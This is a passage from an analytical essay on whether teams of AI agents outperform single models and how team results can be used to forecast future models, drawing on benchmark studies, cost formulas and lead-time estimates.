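tokens in total, while five instances with separate contexts look back over $5 \times L^2/2 = 2.5L^2$, a fifth as many. By the last part, the single agent is still carrying the text of the first four, which it doesn't need. It could delete that text after each part, but it would then count as a team.

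In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and wrote 27 million tokens, an average of 600,000 per agent. A single agent would have needed a context 45 times as long to write that much without deleting anything.

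For comparison, Anthropic also assigned individual agents to separate sections of the code, where they worked without contact. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The team looks about three times as efficient, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the projects' core code, which the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They had only 12 flaws in common. The experiment is good evidence that many agents can search a lot of code, but weak evidence that talking to each other helps them search it better.

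Longer contexts will let each next-generation model cover more material, whether it works alone or in a team. If the material divides cleanly, 45 agents will still be able to cover about 45 times as much as one.

### Training a model to run a team

The preview argument has so far offered two possibilities, that training moves a team's advantage into one model or that the advantage stays with the team. Epoch AI described a third in August 2025, in which developers train models to start other instances, divide the work among them and settle conflicts. The team would remain, but without the hand-written rules that used to organise it.

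In Claude's Research feature, Anthropic's engineers wrote a prompt that defined each agent's role and set how many agents to start for different kinds of question. Epoch AI compared such prompts to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users once added to their questions to make models reason. The phrase became unnecessary after developers trained models to reason without being asked. Rules written in advance also can't anticipate every task, whereas a lead agent can decide how many helpers it needs after seeing the task. With enough trial and error in training, it might learn not to start 50 agents for a simple question.

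Epoch AI acknowledged that teams cost more, so customers may prefer a single agent when better answers are worth little to them. It also acknowledged that large gains require tasks that divide into parts with little shared context. It is unclear how many tasks divide this way, although Epoch AI believed that most economically important ones would. It was confident in the forecast only for the next year or two, because a future kind of model might do parallel work internally.

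Some of the systems that Sang and colleagues survey already fit the description. Models also seem to differ in how well they work together when left to organise themselves. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, where they submitted changes to be merged into the common version of the game.

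Anthropic measured two things: the proportion of submitted changes that the agents merged, and how much each agent worked on files that others had also written. On the second measure, an agent that only ever edits its own files scores zero. The three generations of behaviour looked like this:

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. Groups of 80 submitted 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unfinished, often because they conflicted.
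- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding each other. The typical agent kept to its own files.
- **Sonnet 5** was the only model of the five that both shared code and merged most of its work.

Sonnet 5 was also Anthropic's most recent model in the test, though not the most powerful, so a model's skill at teamwork isn't the same as its general ability. Anthropic similarly warns that coordination won't emerge just because models become more intelligent. The experiment doesn't show what made Sonnet 5 different, or whether anyone trained it to share code. Better teamwork also didn't lead to a better product. Every group produced a game that was hard to learn and had a baffling interface, whichever model it used.

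Copies of one model have particular difficulty dividing up work because they tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build impressive programs of their own choosing, over half chose one of two kinds of project, although they could have consulted each other. Larger groups of identical agents may therefore duplicate much of their work unless they learn to differ.

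Evidence is mixed on whether hand-written rules for organising agents help. In Anthropic's game experiment, neither prescribing the types of team to form nor putting one agent in charge as chief executive made much difference. But *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong et al., 2026) reports large gains from organising agents using ideas from research on human management. The study tested GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 35% of them and a team of four solved 57%. An organisation that first explored different approaches and then had a team check each promising answer solved 78%.

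The reported solve rates don't separate the effect of organisation from that of any extra computation, and with 23 problems, each one changes the rate by more than four points. But in another test, Lattimer and colleagues gained up to 13 points by rearranging the same ten agents. So hand-written organisation could still make a large difference in December 2026, 16 months after Epoch AI predicted its decline. The prediction may still come true, since a model could learn to explore and check in phases, as earlier models learned to reason step by step.

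### Whether more agents add ability or only speed

If teams mainly save time, their scores should have little to do with what future models can solve. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) comes close to this view in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He published the essay in October, after OpenAI's run with 10,000 agents on a famous mathematics problem had drawn attention to very large teams. He argues that more agents let AI solve many problems faster, but do much less to help it solve harder ones.

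Naam was responding to forecasts in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on until progress becomes explosive. Such forecasts often assume that vast numbers of agents working in parallel will greatly speed up discovery. He plots the assumed gains alongside experimental results, first for up to 100 agents and then extended to a billion. He scales every curve so that going from one agent to ten gives a gain of one unit. The measured gains flatten out quickly and may stop altogether, while the assumed gains keep growing until they are orders of magnitude larger.

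He also cites his previous essay, which reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is weaker support, because experiments also need chips and people's time, and a researcher can use many tokens without using a team.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem for research in general. Forecasts of explosive progress usually estimate how fast automation will supply research effort, but they should also estimate how fast society will become able to use large amounts of that effort at once. If a discovery depends on the result of an earlier one, even a million extra researchers may have to wait for the earlier result.

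*Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes Toby Ord's estimate that using ten times as many agents is worth only three to five times as many tokens for one agent. Economists who study research call these diminishing returns the "stepping on toes" effect. If each agent uses the same number of tokens, $n$ agents are worth one agent with $n^\lambda$ times as many, where $\lambda$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.5$, four agents are worth one agent with twice the tokens. To do the same work as a single agent, each of the four needs to write only half as much, so the team takes half the time and uses twice the tokens in total, which matches Ord's own example. Ord concludes that the main reason to use such teams is speed.

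Ord's estimate helps explain Naam's flat curves. Scores on hard problems tend to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tokens goes up tenfold. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the same rise takes a hundred times as many agents. A billion agents would then be equivalent to one agent using about 32,000 times as many tokens, which is only four or five tenfold increases. Ord had hoped that $\lambda$ would turn out lower, and Clark takes the estimate as a sign that teams could make an intelligence explosion more likely. How alarming the estimate is depends on how much each further step in ability matters.

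The best reply to Naam comes from experiments in which agents share discoveries while they work. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared directory and no fixed roles. It first tested them on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems that agents have to explore for themselves. A team of $k$ agents did as well as $4k$ independent ones, and the advantage grew with team size. A team of 33 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0% of the tasks, while 33 independent attempts solved 4.6%. A team also reliably solved one task that no single agent could solve.

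Teams also set records on two open-ended problems. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes while keeping it 99.4% accurate. The best of four independent attempts was 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461. Four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922 on a puzzle about packing irregular shapes. The best of four independent attempts scored 0.893, and the previous record was 0.894.

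These results show that teams can solve harder problems, not just solve problems faster, so Naam's thesis can't be a general rule. They don't overturn his claim about diminishing returns, though. The largest of these teams had 33 members, and Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better when compute was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. The fourfold advantage was also measured against independent attempts, which can't build on each other. A single agent that works for longer can build on its own discoveries, and Ord's estimate suggests it would get more from each token than a team does.

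Others expect far more from teams than Naam does. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, suggests that human-level general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. It points out that major transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of many-celled organisms, were highly social. The analogy is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how quickly gains will come.

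### What today's team can forecast

Developers will run the next model in teams too, because it will still have deadlines to meet, records that its users won't pool and more material than one context holds. In the board game Hex, a network learned to match the search that trained it, and a new search built on that network was stronger again. The preview argument concerns the first of those steps. Let $A$ be the number of points by which a team beats a single agent running the same model. If the next single model matches today's team, then

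$$\text{next team's score} = \text{today's team's score} + A_{\text{next}}.$$

A forecaster can get the first term from today's results, but the second depends on how well copies of a future model will work together. The forecaster can't learn that from today's team or from the next model's solo score.

The hidden-profile experiment shows how large the resulting error can be. Single agents given all the facts scored near 100% whichever model they ran on, so their scores could not be used to predict which groups would do well. Most groups trailed the single agent by more than 60 points, but Mythos 5 groups trailed it by about 15. A forecaster who knew only the solo scores, or only the earlier groups' results, would have had no reason to predict a group score of 85%.

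## Whether the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve

To predict how well the next model will do in a team, a forecaster has to know whether the team's advantage is growing or shrinking. One plausible reason to expect it to shrink is that early teams made up for short contexts, clumsy tool use and unchecked mistakes, and newer models have less trouble with all of these. Researchers could test this by giving weaker and stronger models the same tasks, alone and in teams, and checking whether the team's advantage is smaller for the stronger models.

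### The same tests with an older and a newer model

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the advantage of teams under an older and a newer model on three tests. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming problems, and GSM8K of school maths problems. They took the scores for the older model, ChatGPT, from those published by each team design's inventors, and ran the tests themselves on the newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

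| Test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Gain | Gemini alone | Gemini team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 20.7 | 90.2% | 93.2% | 3.0 |
| MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 16.0 | 79.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 77% | 85% | 8 | 93.8% | 94.6% | 0.8 |

On every test, the newer model gained less than a sixth as much from the team as the older one did. These gains are calculated from the scores, because two of the gains that Gao and colleagues report don't match their scores.

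However, the testers in this comparison differ as well as the models. Inventors of a method tend to report it at its best, and Gao and colleagues could not reproduce the published gains of one programming team. They rewrote its prompts and dropped one of its three agents. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model of ChatGPT's generation, and found that the gain from using a team was smaller with Gemini only on HumanEval, where it fell from 57 of 164 problems to 5. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 solved 390 of 500 problems alone and 392 in a debate, a gain of 0.4 points, which is smaller than Gemini's. On MBPP, the team solved 28 fewer problems than the single agent with GPT-3.5 and 6 more with Gemini.

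The teams also used far more compute, writing 2 to 22 times as many tokens as the single agent on nine sets of tasks. Even if their advantage really did shrink, that might be only because newer models gain less from extra tokens.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests why a team member might become unnecessary. In a programming team, an analyst writes a plan and a coder follows it. They cut the plan short before passing it on and found that only about the first quarter helped. Newer models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash coded well with no plan. A long plan could even do harm, because the other agents sometimes listed so many unlikely cases that the coder lost track of the problem.

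### A controlled comparison of 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organising agents and a benchmark. The models came from three families (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), and the prompts, tools and compute budgets were meant to stay the same.

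The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the five ways of organising agents:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent directs three workers and checks what they send back.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the workers, who can also message each other.

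The effect of a team depended heavily on the task. The table shows average scores from the preprint, with the changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
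| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The two extremes differ in how well the work divides. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used tokens.

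Averaged over all the tests, teams scored 0.3% worse than single agents. Results varied so much that this average is of little use for predicting how teams will do on any particular task.

The teams may have used more compute than the single agents. Kim and colleagues say that all systems used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their settings allowed a single agent at most 10 steps and three debating agents up to 27. They also report that debating teams had about a third as many successes per token as single agents, although the two succeeded about equally often. If the teams did use more compute, their failure to do better on average is stronger evidence against them, and part of their gain on Finance Agent may come from the extra compute.

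### What the single agent's score predicts

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict each configuration's score. They concluded that the single agent's score was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. In the preprint, the terms that matter for this are

$$\text{score} = \ldots + 0.250\,b + 0.040\,m - 0.236\,bm + \ldots$$

Here $b$ is the single agent's score and $m$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two terms that contain $m$ add up to $m(0.040 - 0.236b)$. Adding agents therefore raises the predicted score if $b$ is below $0.040/0.236$, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, and lowers it if $b$ is higher.

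The published version keeps this threshold, but only as a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Its abstract no longer gives the preprint's figure for the threshold, a single-agent score of about 45%. The exact figure was always uncertain, because the data are noisy enough that the true value of the coefficient, estimated at 0.040, could easily be zero or negative.

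A more serious problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be alike, so the configurations are not independent evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the coefficient of $bm$ was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$). The claim that teams help less where the single agent does well depends on that coefficient. The coefficient of $b$ remained significant ($p = 0.004$), but it mostly reflects that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

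Another result from Kim and colleagues gives the claim some separate support. Errors spreading between agents did more damage where the single agent's score was high, and this result did survive the check ($p = 0.030$). When one agent usually gets a task right, a team has less to gain and its members have more correct work to spoil.

The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A much simpler equation in the preprint, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The full equation is more useful for choosing between designs, since it correctly predicted the best one in 87% of the configurations held back for testing. But predicting how much a team will help requires knowing the task as well as the single agent's score. Single agents scored between 32% and 35% on Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus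 and Terminal-Bench, yet the best team's gain ranged from 2% to 81%.

### How far to trust the threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which corresponds to 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The preprint's scores give the same count if a team "helps" whenever the best of the four team designs beats the single agent. The one exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 65% alone and 70% in a debate.

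Each of these scores rests on only 20 tasks, so luck affects them a lot. If four teams each had a 50% chance of success on every task, the best of them would score about 61% on average. Comparing the best of four teams with a single agent's one run therefore favours the teams. The best team won all nine cases below the threshold, but this bias alone could produce many of those wins. The seven cases above the threshold are more informative because the best team won only one of them despite the bias.

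Luck in the single agent's score also helps create the pattern. Suppose a model would solve half of all such tasks, alone or in a team. If it happens to solve only 35% of these 20 when working alone, it falls below the threshold, and the team will probably appear to help. If it happens to solve 65%, it falls above the threshold, and the team will probably appear to hurt. An experimenter could avoid this by classifying the models with one set of runs and measuring the team's gain with a fresh set.

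The results for newer models don't show a clear decline either. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues tested three models that scored higher on a general capability index than any of the nine in the main study. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The nine earlier models gained about three points on average from the best design. Choosing the best team separately for each new model exaggerates the difference, but two gains of 14 points are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models no longer benefit from teams.

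These three models had the same score on the ability index, but the two that did worse alone gained far more from working in teams. That fits a rule based on single-agent performance on a particular task better than one based on the model's general capability. The distinction matters for forecasting because a better model passes the threshold on old tasks but starts below it on harder ones.

### The ceiling on old tests

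Even a team that remains just as useful will gain fewer points as a test becomes easy. Let $p$ be the single agent's score and suppose the team corrects a fixed share $r$ of its failures. The gain is then

$$r(1-p).$$

If a team corrects a fifth of a single agent's failures, it gains 10 points when the agent scores 50%, but only one point when the agent scores 95%. The gain on an old test may therefore shrink only because the model has nearly mastered the test.

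Gao and colleagues gave seven models the same 60 problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, both alone and in a debate. Their data show how the advantage of debate changes across the whole range of model ability.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved by the team | Gain | Share of failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2% |
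| Llama-3-70B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 11 | 3 | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 13 | 3 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 | 23 | 8 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 55 | 2 | 29% |

The weakest models gained almost nothing from working in teams, because several agents that can't solve a problem alone still can't solve it together. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only two problems, but it had failed on only seven, so its team corrected a larger share of failures than any other. Between the two newest models, the advantage fell from eight problems to two but rose as a share of failures. Two problems out of seven are too few to establish that the advantage rose, and the data are no better evidence that it fell.

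Whether the team's advantage shrinks can depend on the scale used to measure it. Statisticians often use log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which give more weight to a point gained near 0% or 100% than to one gained in the middle. On this scale, the gain falls from 0.62 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advantage therefore appears to have shrunk when measured in points or log-odds, but to have grown when measured by the share of failures. The data don't show which scale is right.

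The ceiling alone can't explain why the share of failures that the team corrected also fell in the comparison between ChatGPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It dropped from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K, though those figures still mix results from different testers. The ceiling also can't explain why teams sometimes do worse than a single agent. On PlanCraft, a single agent scored 57%, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet every kind of team scored lower.

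### A test with equal starting points

A better test would use harder tasks for each new model, chosen so that every model gets the same score alone. If each starts at 40%, each has the same room to improve, and the ranking of their gains will be the same whether measured in points, log-odds or the share of failures eliminated. If a team added 15 points for one model, 8 for its successor and 3 for the one after that, the advantage of teams would really be shrinking.

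Terminal-Bench happens to come close to this. Four models in the preprint solved 25–30% of the same 20 tasks alone.

| Model | Alone | Best team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 25% | 30% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 45% | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 50% | 20 |

Within the GPT-5 family, larger models gained more from teams, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the advantage of teams shrank as models improved. But each task is worth five points, so GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini is a single task, and choosing the best of four teams inflates all four gains. The comparison is a useful small example of the right method, but its result could easily change with more tasks.

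A full version would need three further controls. The harder tasks should divide into parts about as easily as the old ones, because a switch from short puzzles to long research projects would favour teams whatever the model. Experimenters should give the single agent as much compute as the team, as Tran and Kiela did. They should also adapt the team to each model, since roles designed for ChatGPT in 2023 may hold back a model that plans and checks its work without being told to, and the gain from using a team could then shrink because the design is outdated.

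### Evidence from scaffolds in general

A team is one kind of scaffold, so it would help to know whether scaffolds in general matter less as models improve. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) compared ways of connecting a model to business software. They gave single agents 729 tasks, such as updating records and ordering equipment. One kind of agent had a fixed set of ready-made tools, one used a web browser, and one had only a terminal, where it could write and run its own code.

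With four frontier models, the terminal agent completed 73–79% of tasks and the agent with ready-made tools completed 33–39%. Browser agents did about as well as terminal agents but cost between two and eight times as much. Much of the difference between the terminal agent and the agent with ready-made tools arose because those tools couldn't do some of the tasks. On tasks that all three kinds of agent could do in principle, the terminal agent led the agent with ready-made tools by 15–22 points.

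Switching to a weaker model lowered scores least when the agent had ready-made tools. When Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score fell by 14 points for the agent with ready-made tools, 31 for the terminal agent and 44 for the browser agent. With ready-made tools, a weak model doesn't have to work out how the software operates. A strong model can work that out itself, so the tools mainly limit what it can try. This supports the idea that models stop needing some kinds of help as they improve, although even the weaker models did best with the terminal.

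In another experiment in the same study, however, only the stronger model benefited from an extra option. Bechard and colleagues gave agents both a terminal and a browser and let them choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.0% with both and 72.7% with the terminal alone, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 78.7% with the terminal alone to 81.4% with both. The improvement is small, but it makes sense that a stronger model would choose better between the two tools. Better models may need fewer fixed procedures and still make better use of extra options. If the same is true of teams, prescribed roles would lose their value sooner than the ability to call on other agents.

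*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that scaffolds still matter. It uses public results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks, most of which tested each model with both a general-purpose scaffold and one specialised for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch saves as much as roughly two years of progress would.

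The study also compared how much the model and the scaffold each explained performance. An equation that predicted accuracy, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the price of the run explained 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the equation more than adding the model's. The best scaffold also depended on the model. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both switched scaffolds, where random ordering would give 50%.

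These results count against the view that only the model matters, but they give little evidence on whether teams are losing their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues had few scaffolds to compare and measured most of them against the same general-purpose one, so a weak baseline would make every alternative look good. The specialised scaffolds may also suit their own benchmarks unusually well. Most of them do not organise teams, and the effect of calling other models is mixed with the effects of prompts, tools and memory. Above all, the data do not track scaffolds over time, so a large effect today could be growing or shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but present this as opinion.

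The business-software study suggests another reason for caution. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the ready-made tools with a single general tool that could send any request to the software, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 32.9% to 73.5%, without a terminal or an elaborate scaffold. A large difference between scaffolds can therefore reflect how much a bad scaffold hinders a capable model rather than how much a good one helps it.

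### Why a gap might close

Even if a careful test found that the advantage of teams was shrinking, it would not show that developers had trained models on team output, because longer contexts, reinforcement learning on final answers or a better base model could each have the same effect. Kim et al. and Gao et al. compared finished commercial and open models without varying their training, so their results can't distinguish between these causes.

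Comparing tasks could help show why the gap between teams and single agents closes. If training on team output is the main cause, the gap should close first on tasks where developers can easily grade a team's work. If general progress is the main cause, it might close at similar single-agent scores on all kinds of task. This comparison would be imperfect because ordinary reinforcement learning also works best where answers are easy to grade.

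A stable gap between teams and single models would be equally ambiguous. Training might reduce what a model gains from a reviewer while also making its copies better at working together, as some of Anthropic's newer models seem to be. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the team's lead unchanged even though the single model had learned to do much of what the old team did.

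## Using team results to forecast the next model

A forecaster can measure how long single models take to catch up with teams, even without knowing why they do. This requires comparable pairs of team and single-model results, but few published results are comparable.

### Defining the lead time

Suppose a team scores $s$ on a test at time $t_0$. For a cost of $c$ per task, its lead time is

$$L(c) = t_1(c) - t_0,$$

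where $t_1(c)$ is the first date on which any single agent scores at least $s$ on the same test, with the same scoring, for no more than $c$ per task.

The definition includes cost because a score is usually expensive to reach at first and gets cheaper later. Suppose a team scores 70% in January at \$30 a task. A single agent matches that score in June for \$20 a task, and another matches it the following June for \$1. The lead time is five months at \$20 a task and 17 months at \$1.

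It is often hard to check whether the later system is a single agent. Developers sell modes that may run several instances under one model name, and they rarely publish details of how these modes work.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so solvers should not be able to prepare for any of them.

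In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, try a preview of its o3 model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 76% with low compute and 88% with high compute. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, OpenAI told the testers to set a "sample" parameter as well as the reasoning effort. The system was similar to a team because this parameter apparently made the model reason through each puzzle several times in parallel and combine the results.

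The table shows later scores on the same version of the test, ARC-AGI-1.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 76% | \$200 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 88% | about \$4,500 |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | not stated |
| Mid-2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | \$0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | \$0.49 |
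| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | perhaps \$44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 86.2% | not stated |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | \$11.64 |

The Gemini figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) and the GPT-5.2 scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Willison quotes ARC Prize's costs for GPT-5.2 Pro and the high-compute preview.

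The low-compute result had a lead time of about a year. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro came within one puzzle of it on the 100-puzzle set, at a cost of 49 cents a task instead of \$200. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed it easily a few weeks after that.

GPT-5.2 Pro beat the 88% result after almost exactly a year, which is the lead time if Pro counts as a single agent. But OpenAI charges 12 times as much per token for Pro as for GPT-5.2 Thinking without explaining the difference, so Pro may itself run several attempts at once. If Pro doesn't count as a single agent, the lead time may be longer, because GPT-5.2 Thinking fell about two puzzles short of that score.

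When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort, 23 points below the preview, so a forecast that the next release would match the preview would have been far too high. The released o3 was a different model and had less compute available. OpenAI also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had no direct training on it, which may explain some of the drop.

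### Scaffolds and new models on ARC-AGI-2

Scores on the harder second version of the test rose in steps, as scaffolds and new models overtook each other. In 2025, two entrants in the ARC Prize competition, Berman and Pang, built scaffolds that generate many candidate solutions to each puzzle, check them against the examples and refine them. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than both, according to the *Addendum*.

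Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at \$0.81 a task. The company Poetiq then built a scaffold that makes the model improve its answers in response to feedback, and Chollet and colleagues confirmed that this raised the score to 54% at \$31 a task. GPT-5.2 Thinking nearly matched that result on 11 December, scoring 52.9%, or about one puzzle fewer on a set of 120. Gemini 3 Pro's own scores had appeared about three weeks earlier, on 18 November.

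OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.2 on Poetiq's output in that time. The near match is evidence of general progress and partly a coincidence of timing, because OpenAI must have almost finished its model when Poetiq published. Still, the scaffold's score would have given a forecaster a good estimate of what the next strong model could do.

Poetiq soon moved its scaffold to GPT-5.2 and scored 75%, The Decoder reports in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC Prize uses different puzzles for its official scores, so the comparison is rough, but the scaffold added about 22 points to GPT-5.2 after adding 23 to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 alone had caught up with the scaffolded Gemini 3 Pro, and the scaffold still raised its score.

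Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build general improvements of this kind into their commercial systems. They also expect the best results on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and from checkers that outsiders add. If they are right, lead times should be shorter for general-purpose scaffolds than for specialised ones.

At least one company has already replaced a team of agents with a newer model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement quotes AJ Orbach, the head of Triple Whale, who says the company collapsed a "fragile, multi-agent system" into one agent with more than 20 tools that is faster and easier to maintain. OpenAI chose the quotation to promote its product, and Orbach gives no scores from which to calculate a lead time.

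### Grok 4 Heavy on Humanity's Last Exam

On 9 July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on the same question. It scored 50.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, according to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025). The ordinary Grok 4, working alone, scored 25.4% on the full test of 2,500 questions, some with images, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Comparing the two scores can't show how much the extra agents helped, because the ordinary Grok 4 got its score without tools such as web search.

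Five months later, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 45.5% with web search and the ability to run code, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0%. Grok 4 Heavy's lead over OpenAI's single agents therefore lasted more than five months, if the scores are comparable. They may not be, since OpenAI doesn't say that it left out the questions with images.

The cost condition can't be applied because xAI published no cost per question for Grok 4 Heavy. It sold the system through a subscription of \$300 a month, according to TestingCatalog's *xAI introduces Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy*. A subscriber who asked 100 questions a month would pay \$3 for each, and one who asked 1,000 would pay 30 cents, but neither figure shows what xAI spent on computation.

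### Calculating a lead time from costs

Where no single agent has matched a team yet, a forecaster can estimate the lead time from two numbers. Let $F$ be the team's cost per task divided by the cost of one agent running the same model. Let $r$ be the factor by which the cost of a fixed level of performance falls each year. After $t$ years, the team's score costs $F/r^t$ times what one agent costs today. It comes within one agent's budget when $r^t = F$, which gives

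$$t = \frac{\log F}{\log r}.$$

If a team costs 30 times as much as one agent and costs fall tenfold a year, the lead time is $\log 30/\log 10$, or about 1.5 years. If costs fall fivefold a year, it is about 2.1 years. A larger budget shortens the lead time. Someone willing to pay three times today's single-agent cost needs only a tenfold fall, which takes one year at the faster rate.

Moderate errors in both numbers produce a wide range of lead times. If the true cost ratio is between 15 and 60 and the yearly fall is between fivefold and tenfold, the lead time could be between 1.2 and 2.5 years. The cost ratio can be much more uncertain than that, since Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which changing the scaffold altered the cost of the same accuracy about a hundredfold.

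The formula also assumes that the team was the cheapest way to get its score. If it wasn't, the formula overestimates the lead time. For example, if a single agent could have matched the 30-fold team by spending only ten times its usual amount, the score would cost 10 units instead of 30. With costs falling tenfold a year, the lead time would then be one year instead of 1.5.

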